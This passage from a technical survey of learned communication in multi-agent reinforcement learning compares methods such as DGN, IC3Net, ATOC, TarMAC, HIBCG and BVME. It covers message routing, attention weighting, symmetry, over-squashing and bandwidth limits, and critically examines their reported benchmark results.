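The survey also separates peer-to-peer systems from those with a proxy, a central node that takes no actions in the environment. All agents send their vectors to the proxy, which runs the graph neural network over the whole team and sends each agent its result. Information about the target could reach agent 1 in two messages, one to the proxy and one from it, however many layers the network has. But the proxy must be able to exchange messages with every agent. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider this realistic in some settings,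 such as a warehouse, but restrictive for a fleet of drones.

Six of the twelve methods the survey compares use a proxy as their main design. Two of these, DICG and GAAC, use it only to train a critic, so their agents do not communicate at execution and any improvement comes from training. MAGE-X, which the survey lists among the distributed methods, still needs a central supervisor to assign goals at execution.

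### DGN: attention over two hops

*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018) presents DGN, a peer-to-peer system built around Q-learning. An encoder turns each agent's observation into a vector, which then goes through two rounds of attention. Agents receive information only from their neighbours, but the second round passes on what those neighbours received in the first, so information travels two hops. Each round uses eight attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights whose results the network joins. The Q-network receives the vectors from before and after each round, so it can use the agent's own observation as well as information from up to two hops away.

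All agents share parameters. The system trains on stored experience, including the graph at each step, and recomputes the messages from the stored observations with its current weights. When it estimates the value of the next step, it pretends that the graph has not changed, because rapid changes made learning harder. A further term discourages sudden shifts of attention:

loss = (r + γ max Q(next) − Q(now))² + λ KL(α(now) ‖ α(next))

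KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares an agent's second-round attention weights at consecutive time steps. The value of λ is 0.03.

Jiang and colleagues tested DGN in three simulated tasks, with three neighbours per agent. In the battle task, 20 agents fight 12 stronger enemies on a 30 × 30 grid. Each agent sees an 11 × 11 square. Killing an enemy takes six hits, so agents have to attack together. The table gives results from 30 test games.

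| System | Mean reward | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.91 | 2.27 |
| DGN without the attention-stability term | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| The same, with averages instead of attention | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Mean-field Q-learning, which uses neighbours' average action | 0.70 | 2.09 |
| CommNet | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Independent Q-learning | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The first three systems have the same communication channel, so the differences between them come from how agents combine messages and how they train. Attention accounts for most of the improvement. The gap of 0.94 between DGN and independent Q-learning is a less reliable measure of what messages add, because independent Q-learning was the only team that did not communicate, and it got worse during training. Early on, its agents huddled in a corner and earned relatively high rewards, but they later settled on more passive behaviour that earned much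 less. Jiang and colleagues did not test a non-communicating team with memory or a central critic.

In the jungle task, 20 agents share 12 sources of food. An agent earns 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, which loses 4, so each attack lowers the team's total reward by 2. DGN's mean reward was 0.66, against 0.30 for CommNet and 0.24 for independent Q-learning, and its agents attacked each other far less. Performance improved as the number of neighbours rose from one to three, but with four it fell to about the level with one. More incoming messages can therefore make learning harder, even though the agents could in principle ignore them.

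The routing task has a stronger baseline without communication. The agents are data packets that choose their way through a network of 20 routers whose links have limited capacity. Jiang and colleagues compared the learned systems with a fixed rule under which each packet follows the shortest path and waits whenever the next link is full. They trained the learned systems with 20 packets and ran them with more packets without retraining. The table shows the average number of time steps to delivery.

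| Packets | Shortest-path rule | DGN | Mean-field Q-learning | CommNet | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 46.7 |
| 40 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 83.6 |
| 60 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 27.0 | 132.0 |

With 20 packets, DGN was almost six times as fast as independent Q-learning but only 8% faster than the shortest-path rule. Its advantage over the rule was 28% with 40 packets and 14% with 60. The rule needs a map of the network but no messages between packets, so most of DGN's apparent gain over the learners that don't communicate reflects their poor training. DGN beat the rule with up to 140 packets, seven times as many as in training. Beyond that, the network was so congested that looking for detours only added delay.

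In the battle task, two rounds also gave a steadier learning curve than one. The paper on DG-MAPPO, a later method, tests the effect of the number of hops more directly.

### What identical agents cannot do

Shared weights and order-independence also limit what a team can do. Suppose nobody in the line of four sees a target, so all features are 0. Agents 1 and 4 are then mirror images, and so are agents 2 and 3. The two agents in each pair start with equal vectors and receive equal messages, so the shared functions give them equal new vectors. The same happens in every later round, so agents 1 and 4 will always choose actions with the same probabilities, even if the best plan is for one to go left and the other right.

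Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state as a theorem that agents in symmetric positions with equal observations get equal outputs. Their wording requires only the two agents' observations to match, but the symmetry must preserve every agent's observations. If agents 1 to 4 have features 0, 0, 1 and 0, neither agent 1 nor agent 4 sees the target, but only agent 4 has a neighbour that does, so their outputs can differ.

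The lever game shows how symmetry can hurt performance. Without their identity numbers, the five agents would all assign the same probabilities to the five levers. If each picked its most probable lever, they would all pull the same one and score 0.2. If they chose at random, their expected score would be at most 0.67.

Message passing also cannot tell some different graphs apart. Six agents with identical observations each have two neighbours whether they form one ring of six or two separate rings of three. Every agent receives the same messages in both cases, so the agents cannot tell which arrangement they are in, however many rounds they run. The Weisfeiler–Leman test, a classical procedure for comparing graphs that repeatedly recolours each node according to its neighbours' colours, also fails to distinguish these two arrangements. Message passing cannot distinguish any two graphs that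 this test cannot.

Morris and colleagues study two remedies, adding either a unique identity or random numbers to each agent's observation. They prove that with either addition, some graph neural network can approximate any function whose outputs are reordered in the same way as the agents. With random numbers, the approximation is accurate with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Such a network can also assign any chosen set of actions to symmetric agents. In the proof, the agent with the highest number takes the first action on a list, the agent with the next-highest takes the second, and so on.

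The theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The proof also uses a summary of the whole team's vectors in every round. Agents with short-range radios would need extra rounds to assemble that summary.

To test the remedies, Morris and colleagues added them to six communication methods, including CommNet and DGN, with four rounds of messages per action. In one task, four drones with identical views must spread out over a field to find a target. When agents always took their most probable action, identities cut CommNet's average search from 13.8 steps to 9.6. When agents sampled their actions, the improvement was smaller, from 11.5 to 9.8. Sampling can lead identical agents to act differently, and agents that remember their actions can then continue to diverge. DGN hardly improved with identities, going from 13.4 steps to 13.3.

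The other new task tests whether agents can distinguish graphs. Robots attached to boxes cannot see their surroundings and can talk only to adjacent robots. They must work out whether they hold a large box, which eight robots must move with a strong push, or a small one, which four can move with a normal push. A random team would almost never move the large box, so Morris and colleagues added expert demonstrations to training. DGN's share of boxes cleared rose from 0.60 to 0.76 with identities and to 0.96 when a quarter of each observation was random. Some unmodified methods also did well, because robots with memory can alternate between normal and strong pushes without knowing which box they hold.

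Both additions have drawbacks. In a task where five predators search for stationary prey, making a quarter of each observation random cut CommNet's success rate from 88% to 48%, and randomness generally slowed learning. Identities caused less harm on the standard tasks, but training may tie behaviour to particular identities. The experiments also gave each identity its own input, which sets a maximum team size for the network. Morris and colleagues found no single best choice.

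They also recommend increasing message size times the number of rounds at least in proportion to the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team would require at least quadrupling that product. The advice draws on Andreas Loukas's results on how much information the nodes of a network must exchange to identify its structure.

### Over-squashing

Even with enough rounds, each vector may have to hold too much information, because the number of nodes within K hops can grow exponentially with K while the vectors stay the same length. Alon and Yahav (2020) named this problem over-squashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*.

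An experiment on binary trees demonstrated how hard it is to summarise many nodes' information in a single vector. Information flows from the leaves to the root. Each leaf has a label and a number, and the root must output the label of the leaf whose number matches its own. The networks had enough layers for information from every leaf to reach the root. Graph convolution reached 100% training accuracy at depth 3 but only 70% at depth 4. Graph attention succeeded at depth 4, but every network tested failed at depth 5. Attention gains one level because the root can ignore the branch without the matching leaf, so a single vector has to summarise only half the leaves.

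Part of this failure is unavoidable. A tree of depth r has 2ʳ leaves, and swapping two leaves under the same parent makes no difference, so there are (2ʳ)!/2^(2ʳ − 1) distinct ways to label the leaves. A vector of d 32-bit numbers can distinguish 2^(32d) cases, so with d = 32, perfect accuracy is impossible beyond depth 7. The networks failed at smaller depths because training did not find the most compact encoding.

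Alon and Yahav took existing networks that predict molecular properties and connected all pairs of nodes in the last layer. This cut the average error by 42%, while doubling the vector length cut it by 5.5%. To make the same change, a team of agents would need a direct link between every pair, or a proxy for one.

How well messages travel depends on the graph's shape as well as its size. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, a 2026 survey, measures over-squashing by how strongly one node's final vector responds to a small change in another's starting vector. This influence fades with distance, especially if only a few paths connect two parts of the graph. In the line of four, agent 1's response to agent 4 after three rounds of averaging is 1/18, and the weights of graph convolution also multiply to 1/18. *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs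 via curvature* (Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to bottleneck edges and proposed rewiring the graph around them, but agents can use a new edge only if their radios can support it.

In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) argue that over-squashing and over-smoothing matter less in practice than the theory suggests, because the useful information is usually only a few hops away. In their experiments on standard datasets, such as citation networks and molecules, rewiring did not consistently improve accuracy. Methods that prevent over-smoothing kept deep networks accurate but rarely made them much better than shallow ones.

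None of those datasets involves agents, so the result applies to agents only in tasks where nearby information is enough. Robots spread evenly over a floor face a milder problem than the trees do, because the number of robots within K hops grows roughly as K². But if a single robot links two groups, everything one group learns about the other must still pass through that robot's messages.

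## How agents choose whom to address and when to speak

Extra links shorten the path between two agents, but they also bring each receiver more irrelevant messages. In a rescue team, a report of smoke in the kitchen matters to a firefighting robot but hardly at all to a bomb-disposal robot. Many systems therefore train agents to choose when to send messages, how much weight to give each one they receive, and which links to use.

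### How broadcasting can hurt

Training can go worse with a communication channel than without one, even when messages carry no penalty and agents could ignore them. Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, put 50 agents and 50 landmarks on a plane, rewarded each agent for being close to a landmark and penalised collisions. Each agent saw the three nearest agents and four landmarks. The table compares their selective system, ATOC, with four alternatives over 30 test games.

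| System | Landmarks occupied | Collisions | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOC | 92% | 13 | −0.04 |
| ATOC, messages switched off after training | 40% | 47 | −0.22 |
| DDPG, which is ATOC trained without messages | 22% | 32 | −0.14 |
| BiCNet, which links all agents through a recurrent network | 16% | 51 | −0.52 |
| CommNet, which averages all messages | 12% | 59 | −0.60 |

Both broadcasting systems did worse than the silent DDPG team on every measure. In CommNet, a message from a neighbour heading for the same landmark has a weight of 1/49, and Jiang and Lu argue that the other 48 messages act as noise. CommNet's agents became cautious and tended to circle landmarks without occupying them. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of broadcasting, because CommNet differs from ATOC in more than who talks to whom, and Jiang and Lu did not test an ATOC team that always communicates.

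### IC3Net: a gate on each sender

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave CommNet's agents a choice between speaking and staying silent. In their system, IC3Net, each agent k has a recurrent network with a memory vector hₖ. A small gate network turns hₖ into two probabilities and draws gₖ, which is 1 if the agent speaks at the next step and 0 if it does not. Agent j then receives

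cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) C Σ gₖhₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

where J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix. The sum is over speakers only, but the divisor stays at J − 1. If one agent in a team of ten speaks, its vector still arrives scaled down to 1/9. The gate removes unwanted messages without undoing the dilution of the wanted ones.

Backpropagation cannot pass through a sampled yes/no decision, so the gate that controls whether an agent speaks learns by REINFORCE, as if speaking were an action. This training signal is noisy because the return also depends on every other decision the team made.

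IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward, whereas CommNet trains all agents on the team's average. In Singh and colleagues' predator-prey task, ten predators search a 20 × 20 grid for a stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and then earns 0.05 per step. Reaching the prey therefore raises a predator's own reward by 0.10 per step but the team's average by only 0.01, an increase easily obscured by changes in the other nine predators' rewards.

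Individual rewards can also give agents a reason to stop communicating. In a competitive version of the task, predators that reach the prey split the 0.05 reward, so a second arrival halves the first predator's reward. These predators learned to communicate while searching and to stop once they had reached the prey. In the cooperative version, where each arrival raises everyone's reward, the gate stayed close to 1. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate at 1 in cooperative tasks. They did so in their traffic experiments, so learning when to communicate does not explain IC3Net's lead over CommNet there.

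The StarCraft experiments separate the effect of messages from that of rewards. In the exploration task, ten medics have 60 steps to find an enemy on a 50 × 50 map. In the combat task, ten marines fight three stronger enemies. The table gives the share of games won.

| Task | Silent, average reward | CommNet, average reward | Silent, individual rewards | IC3Net, individual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
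| Exploration | 18.0% | 9.2% | 35.4% | 64.2% |
| Combat | 51.8% | 88.0% | 74.6% | 87.4% |

With average rewards, messages halved the success rate in exploration. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet's agents gathered in one place before searching together, which wastes time in exploration but concentrates fire in combat. With individual rewards, messages raised the exploration success rate by 29 points. Comparing IC3Net with the silent team on average rewards would show a gain of 46 points, but part of that gain would come from the change in rewards rather than from communication. IC3Net's exploration result also varied between runs by about 18 points either way.

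### ATOC: comparing actions with and without messages

In ATOC, an agent's network turns its observation into a vector that also reflects the agent's intended action. Every 15 steps, a classifier uses this vector to determine whether the agent should start communicating. If so, the agent invites a limited number of visible neighbours to form a group, preferring those that no other agent has invited. A bidirectional recurrent network combines the group's vectors and returns a new one to each member, which uses it to choose an action. An agent that belongs to two groups can carry information between them.

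Jiang and Lu train the classifier on an estimate of what the conversation was worth. For a group G, the critic evaluates the actions aⱼ that the members chose with messages and the actions āⱼ that they would have chosen without them:

ΔQ = (1/|G|) Σ [Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) − Q(oⱼ, āⱼ)], summed over the members j of G

Here |G| is the number of members and oⱼ is what member j observes. At the end of each episode, the algorithm rescales the ΔQ values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and trains the classifier to predict the rescaled values. This feedback is more specific than IC3Net's because it compares two courses of action in the same situation, but its accuracy depends on the critic's.

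Because the values are rescaled within each episode, the classifier learns which conversations were better than the others, which is not quite the same as learning whether to talk. If the three conversations in an episode had values of −3, −2 and −1, all three did harm, but their training labels would be 0, 0.5 and 1.

Jiang and Lu also had 50 agents push a heavy ball to a target. On a normalised scale, ATOC scored 0.95, BiCNet 0.77, CommNet 0.71 and DDPG, which has no communication, 0.50. When they switched off ATOC's messages without retraining it, it still scored 0.86. Messages at execution therefore account for at most 0.09 of ATOC's 0.45 lead over DDPG, and the rest comes from training with communication. ATOC depended much more on its messages in the landmark task, where switching them off cut occupied landmarks from 92% to 40% and left the team with more collisions than DDPG.

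*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) tests a variant of IC3Net that replaces the learned gate with a fixed rule. Two agents communicate when their learned beliefs about the world differ by more than a threshold. With the best threshold, episodes on the 20 × 20 predator-prey grid averaged 73.8 steps, compared with 75.3 for IC3Net and the full 80 allowed for a team that did not communicate. But Singh and colleagues had reported 52.4 steps for IC3Net on a grid of that size, so Kaman's improvement is over a much weaker IC3Net team than theirs. The rule also requires agents to know each other's beliefs, which itself takes communication.

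### TarMAC: weighing each message

A gate applies to everyone who might listen. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, let the sender's message count more for some receivers than for others. Each message has two parts, a signature kᵢ of 16 numbers, which describes whom the message is for, and a value vᵢ of 32 numbers, which holds the content. The receiver j computes a query qⱼ from its own memory and compares it with every signature:

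αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√d)

cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢvᵢ

Here αⱼᵢ is the attention weight that receiver j gives to sender i, d is the length of a signature, and cⱼ is the combined message that receiver j uses at the next step. Agents also receive their own messages, so an agent that needs no information from the others can attend to itself.

Suppose signatures have d = 4 numbers, so √d = 2, and the third number indicates how much blue the sender sees. An agent looking for something blue has the query (0, 0, 4, 0) and receives three messages. To keep the sum short, each message's value is a single number, the column where the sender stands.

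| Sender | Signature | qⱼ·kᵢ/√d | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 40 | 9.8 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 20 | 1.8 |

The combined message is 18.2, although the best match is in column 10 and no agent is in column 18. If training doubled the query, the weights would become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the result would move to 13.7. Longer value vectors and more layers can keep the contributions separate, but the softmax never reduces any of them to zero. TarMAC also doesn't save bandwidth, because every agent still broadcasts to all the others and the signature makes each message 50% longer.

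Das and colleagues tested the system on SHAPES, a grid of coloured shapes in which four agents each see a 5 × 5 patch and must find a goal. The reward at each step is the share of agents on their goals. They also used House3D, in which four agents must use camera images to find a fireplace in a simulated house within 500 steps. The table gives success rates.

| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
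|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 × 30, all seek red | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, all seek red | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, goals red, red, green and blue | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| House3D, fireplace | 62.1% | 64.3% | 68.9% |

When all four agents had the same target colour, every receiver needed the same information, and attention did no better than plain averaging. When their targets differed, messages added 13 points and attention another 3, though the 3-point gain is close to the margin of error over five runs. In House3D, the success rates without messages and with averaging are too close to tell apart, but the average number of steps fell from 186.5 without messages to 101.3 with averaging and 82.5 with TarMAC.

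A team can also combine a gate with attention. When Das and colleagues replaced IC3Net's average with TarMAC's attention weights, the 20 × 20 predator-prey task took 41.7 steps instead of 52.4, and a second round of messages reduced that to 35.6. A second round also helped in their traffic junction task, more than longer messages did.

### Learning which links exist

Since the softmax gives every message some weight, a receiver with many neighbours always takes in a little from each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, add a yes/no decision before the softmax. Their system, GA-Comm, starts by linking all pairs of agents. For agent i, a two-way recurrent network reads the pairs (hᵢ, hⱼ) for all other agents j in turn and outputs 1 to keep each link or 0 to cut it. Reading in both directions lets the decision about one agent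 depend on all the others, and the Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through these decisions during training. Ordinary attention then weighs the messages on the remaining links.

In the three-message example, cutting the link to sender 3 would remove its 1.8 from the total. As Liu and colleagues write the formula, the cut link still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax's denominator, so the other two weights would stay at 0.67 and 0.24 and no longer add up to 1. The outcome also depends on the order in which the recurrent network reads the agents.

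Liu and colleagues also applied the same two stages inside a critic, in GA-AC, whose agents do not communicate at execution.

MAGIC, which Niu, Paleja and Gombolay introduced in 2021, has a scheduler that uses all the agents' vectors to produce a directed graph, in which agent 1 may send to agent 2 without receiving a message back. The scheduler produces a new graph for the second round. This makes sense because an agent that received information about a target in the first round may now have something useful to send.

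CommFormer (2024) learns one communication graph for the whole task. It trains the adjacency matrix, a table with an entry for every possible link between agents, by gradient descent along with the policy. The graph is fixed after training, so agents don't have to work out whom to contact at each step, but they also can't change partners when the situation changes.

### Robots of different kinds

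These systems usually use one set of weights for every agent. That is awkward for a team of camera drones and ground robots that carry water but cannot see far, because their observations differ in size and meaning. HetNet gives each class of robot its own weights. A drone's network can then turn images into messages while a ground robot's network turns messages into movements, and the drones still share one set of weights.

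Adding an identity number to each observation takes fewer parameters than using separate weights for each class, but one network must then fit all the roles. With separate weights, each role has its own network, but that network has less training data because only robots of that class contribute. Two robots of the same class in symmetric positions also still get identical outputs.

### Charging for links

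Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the team pay for every link. Their system, HIBCG, first sorts the agents into groups. It then describes each possible link by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and charges a penalty for its distance from a reference distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀²:

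penalty = ½[(σ² + μ²)/σ₀² − 1 + log(σ₀²/σ²)]

In most tasks, σ₀ is 0.1 for links within a group and 0.01 for links between groups. For a link with μ = 0.1, the μ² term of the penalty is therefore 0.5 within a group and 50 between groups. Links between groups remain only if they improve the team's value estimates enough to outweigh this penalty. A second penalty limits how much information each agent's combined message can hold.

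The experiments used short StarCraft battles and MAgent, a grid battle with up to 100 agents. MMM2 is a StarCraft map with ten units of three types, including medical craft that heal the others. The table gives the win rate on MMM2 and the average return on MAgent.

| System | MMM2 | MAgent, 36 agents | MAgent, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIBCG | 81.4% | 2.74 | 0.83 |
| HIBCG with equal charges for all links | 54.2% | 1.72 | 0.42 |
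| BVME, which compresses messages only | 75.5% | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| CommFormer | 77.4% | 2.50 | −0.52 |
| ExpoComm (2025), which uses a fixed pattern of links | 20.4% | 1.66 | −0.98 |
| QMIX, a silent team | 38.6% | 2.19 | −0.22 |

On MMM2, HIBCG more than doubled the silent team's win rate but beat CommFormer by only 4 points, less than the standard deviation of either system across five runs. When Duan and colleagues reversed the penalties so that links between groups were penalized less than links within them, the win rate fell to 51.1%, which suggests that the grouping matters. On a map with 25 identical marines, silent QMIX won 98.1% of battles and HIBCG 97.2%, which left little room for communication to improve results. ExpoComm did much better on the newer StarCraft maps, where the mix of units changes from game to game, and practically tied with HIBCG on one of them, at 51.1% against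 50.9%.

### SACHI: attention without cutting

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) keeps every link in a complete graph of agents and rescales the links using one set of attention weights computed for the whole team. Two layers of query-and-key attention then combine the agents' vectors, and each agent adds the result to its original vector before choosing an action.

Gupta and colleagues compared SACHI with twelve baselines on five small cooperative tasks, with two to twelve agents and two million training steps. SACHI came first on three tasks and a close second on two. The size of its advantage depends on the baseline. In a task where agents must hide their target from an opponent, SACHI scored 85.0, compared with 10.5 for QMIX and 79.8 for QTRAN, neither of which uses communication, and 83.5 for DGN.

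In the Reference task, each of two agents knows only the other's destination. After two million training steps, SACHI scored −25.4 and DCG, which learns values for pairs of actions, scored −27.3. After ten million, SACHI scored −22.2 and DCG −22.5, so most of SACHI's earlier lead came from learning faster. Over the same period, its lead over QMIX, whose agents don't communicate, shrank from 3.4 to 1.7.

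An experiment on the same task varied how agents combine messages while keeping the number of weights equal. Query-and-key attention scored about −26, a simpler form of attention −30, graph convolution −35, and a network that ignored the graph −40. This ranking supports the view that a receiver should weigh messages by its own needs. However, the −40 is a poor measure of what a team can do without communicating, since QMIX scored −28.8 without a graph.

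Some of these tasks were designed to test communication over a limited channel. In one, an agent must send its partner a secret over a public channel without letting an eavesdropper read it. SACHI mixes the partners' vectors inside one network, so the secret can reach the partner without using the public channel. Its high score on this task therefore does not show that the agents learned a code.

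### What an attention weight does not show

Researchers often plot attention weights to explain what agents tell each other. Das and colleagues describe a SHAPES game in which agent 2 passes over a blue shape. Agent 4, which needs to find blue, then begins to attend to agent 2 and later reaches blue. They infer that agent 2's signature encoded the colour and its value encoded the location. This is plausible, but the weights alone do not show that agent 4 would have gone elsewhere without the message.

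One reason is that the weights must add up to 1, so even if three messages are all useless, at least one gets a weight of 1/3 or more. A receiver may also give a large weight to a report of something it can already see, and act as it would have without the report. The message with the largest weight doesn't always have the most influence, either. In the three-message example, sender 1 has a weight of 0.67 and contributes 6.7 to the total, which is less than the 9.8 from sender 2, whose weight is 0.24.

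Duan and colleagues show that on MAgent with 64 agents, HIBCG learned a graph with dense links inside two groups, which match the flanks of the battlefield, and few links between them. But they also report that on MAgent and the newer StarCraft maps, the messages soon became uninformative, and removing them left the scores unchanged to two decimal places. Since HIBCG's graph can affect an agent's action only through its message, the links had no effect on how the trained team played, and HIBCG's lead over silent QMIX on MAgent must come from training. Duan and colleagues think the agents' observations already contained enough information. To find out whether a message matters, an experimenter has to change or remove it and see whether the action changes.

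### Who needs to know everything first

A system that learns which agents should talk may need information from all of them to decide. The table shows what information each system needs during execution to choose speakers, weights or links.

| System | What the choice requires |
|---|---|
| IC3Net | The sender's own memory |
| ATOC | The sender's own vector, then agreement among neighbours on who joins which group |
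| TarMAC | Every message, which the receiver weighs itself |
| GA-Comm | Every agent's vector, before any link is cut |
| MAGIC | Every agent's vector, before the scheduler draws the graph |
| CommFormer | Nothing new, because training fixed the graph |
| HIBCG | Every agent's observation at every step |
| SACHI | Every agent's vector at every step |

GA-Comm, MAGIC, HIBCG and SACHI need either a central proxy or a full broadcast before they can select anything. Their selection may make learning easier and reduce computation, but it would do little to reduce traffic on a radio network, because the agents have already sent their information. Gupta and colleagues write that SACHI needs no explicit communication protocol at execution, but each agent's action values depend on its teammates' current observations, so those observations must still reach it.

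HIBCG has an alternative mode that stores one graph after training and reuses it, as CommFormer does. Agents then do not need to pool their observations to choose links, but they still need to exchange messages along those links. Duan and colleagues' main results come from the central version, so they do not show how well a team would perform with a stored graph.

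## What limited, noisy or hostile channels do to learned messages

Most experiments on learned communication assume that agents can send vectors of real numbers without limit and that every message arrives immediately and intact. Actual radio links limit how much agents can send, lose some messages and delay others. An attacker or an adversarial teammate can also use them to mislead the team.

### The load of an ordinary design

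In an example team of 20 agents, each message holds 32 numbers of 32 bits, and the agents communicate in two rounds per action and take ten actions a second. One message has 32 × 32 = 1,024 bits, so each agent sends 1,024 × 2 × 10 = 20,480 bits a second. The table gives the resulting loads in kilobits per second.

| | Messages to all 19 teammates | Messages to 4 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent receives | 389 | 82 |
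| The team sends, if one transmission reaches all listeners | 410 | 410 |
| The team sends, if every listener needs its own copy | 7,782 | 1,638 |

An ordinary Wi-Fi network could carry most of these loads, but common low-power radios have a nominal rate of 250 kilobits per second, too little for any of the team totals on one shared channel. Even with a single transmission per message, the team makes 400 transmissions a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds for each, including headers and gaps. Short range helps because distant groups can transmit at the same time. It also limits how fast the number of links grows with the team. Doubling the team doubles the number of links if each agent has four neighbours, but roughly quadruples it if every agent is linked to every other.

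### Putting a price on information

Designers can shorten messages by hand, but they may cut the wrong numbers. The information bottleneck instead makes agents pay for what their messages reveal. Let H be everything the sender has seen and received, and M its message. Training then minimises

task loss + β I(H; M)

The mutual information I(H; M) measures how much the message M reveals about H, and β sets how heavily that information is penalised. With a suitable β, a robot's message should keep the target's position and leave out the colour of the walls.

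Calculating I(H; M) exactly requires p(m), the distribution of messages over all situations, which is rarely known. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, replace it with a fixed normal distribution z(m) in their system, IMAC. For any choice of z,

I(H; M) = E[KL(p(m|h) ‖ z(m))] − KL(p(m) ‖ z(m))

The quantity subtracted in the last term is never negative, so the first term is an upper bound on the information, and IMAC penalises that bound.

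Suppose a message is one number with variance 1, whose mean is +2 for "target seen" and −2 for "no target", and z has mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is 2²/2 = 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, although a yes-or-no report contains at most one bit. If the sender instead draws the number from z regardless of what it sees, the penalty is zero and the message carries no information.

Pure noise reveals nothing, yet sending it over a digital link takes as many bits as sending a useful number with the same distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that a channel's bandwidth limits the entropy of its messages, which includes both noise and content. They control entropy through the messages' variance, since a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. In their experiments, they simulate a narrow channel by reducing the variance at execution and do not count transmitted bits.

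In one test, four predators chased two faster prey, and Wang and colleagues matched each method's predators against each method's prey. IMAC's predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. The results were less clear when they narrowed the channel and compared IMAC with MADDPG, a method with a central critic, to which they had added messages. When they cut the variance of IMAC's messages from 10 to 5, its predators beat MADDPG's under the same limit against four of six kinds of prey. When they cut it from 5 to 1, IMAC's predators lost to MADDPG's against four of the six. IMAC's predators without any cut did best against five of the six, so it seems safer to train for the expected bandwidth than to limit messages afterwards.

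### BVME: fewer numbers per message

*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the bottleneck to a graph of agents. Its method, BVME, adds a random sampling step and a penalty to GACG, a system that learns a sparse graph and passes ordinary vectors over it. The penalty has the same formula as HIBCG's penalty on links but applies to message contents. The table gives win rates on two StarCraft maps, with message length as a share of observation length.

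| System | Message length | 3s5z | 8m_vs_9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACG | 30% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| BVME | 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| BVME | 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| BVME | 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% |

BVME therefore matched or beat GACG with 67% to 83% fewer numbers per message. When both used a message length of 5%, BVME's win rate was 5 to 10 points higher on these maps. On 8m_vs_9m, however, GACG learned slightly better at lengths of 12.5% and 15%. On a fully connected graph, BVME added nothing on one map and 2 points on the other. Duan and colleagues explain that agents receiving many messages can make up for what any one message leaves out.

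Part of the gain may come from tuning. Changing the strength of the penalty and the width of its reference distribution moved the win rate on 3s5z between 86.8% and 92.7%, a spread larger than the gain in the table. Training the Q-network on the average message instead of a noisy sample lowered the win rate on 3s5z from about 88% to 82%. As in DIAL, noise keeps the sender from encoding fine detail in its messages.

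BVME's savings are in the count of numbers rather than bits, and its penalty acts on the vector an agent holds after the graph network has combined its neighbours' messages. GACG also needs a proxy to receive every agent's vector before the graph can be constructed. The results show that agents can act well on a short summary, but not how much less data a radio would have to send.

A system that sends discrete codes comes closer to that measurement. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combines the bottleneck with a learned codebook, so each message consists of entries from a fixed list. On a single synthetic task, it reports 71.4% less bandwidth and a 181.8% improvement over teams without communication.

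### When only the start of a message arrives

If a link can fail mid-message, the order of the numbers in the message matters. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, train agents to send the most useful information first. Their system, AH-VIB, generates a message one number at a time, each depending on those before it. During training, it cuts messages at random points and penalises any resulting drop in the critic's estimate of the team's return.

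Three agents with narrow fields of view had to inspect objects on a grid. When only the first quarter of each message arrived, AH-VIB's mean return was −0.2, compared with −6.2 for a bottleneck without ordering. With whole messages, CommNet had the highest mean return at −0.1, compared with −0.4 for AH-VIB. These returns are a poor measure of how well the teams inspected the objects, because seeing every visible surface earns about 0.67, while each pair of agents that stays too close together loses 0.5 per step. The average of −6.2 therefore mostly reflects crowding. Returns for that method also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 21.6.

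### SchedNet: a few speakers per step

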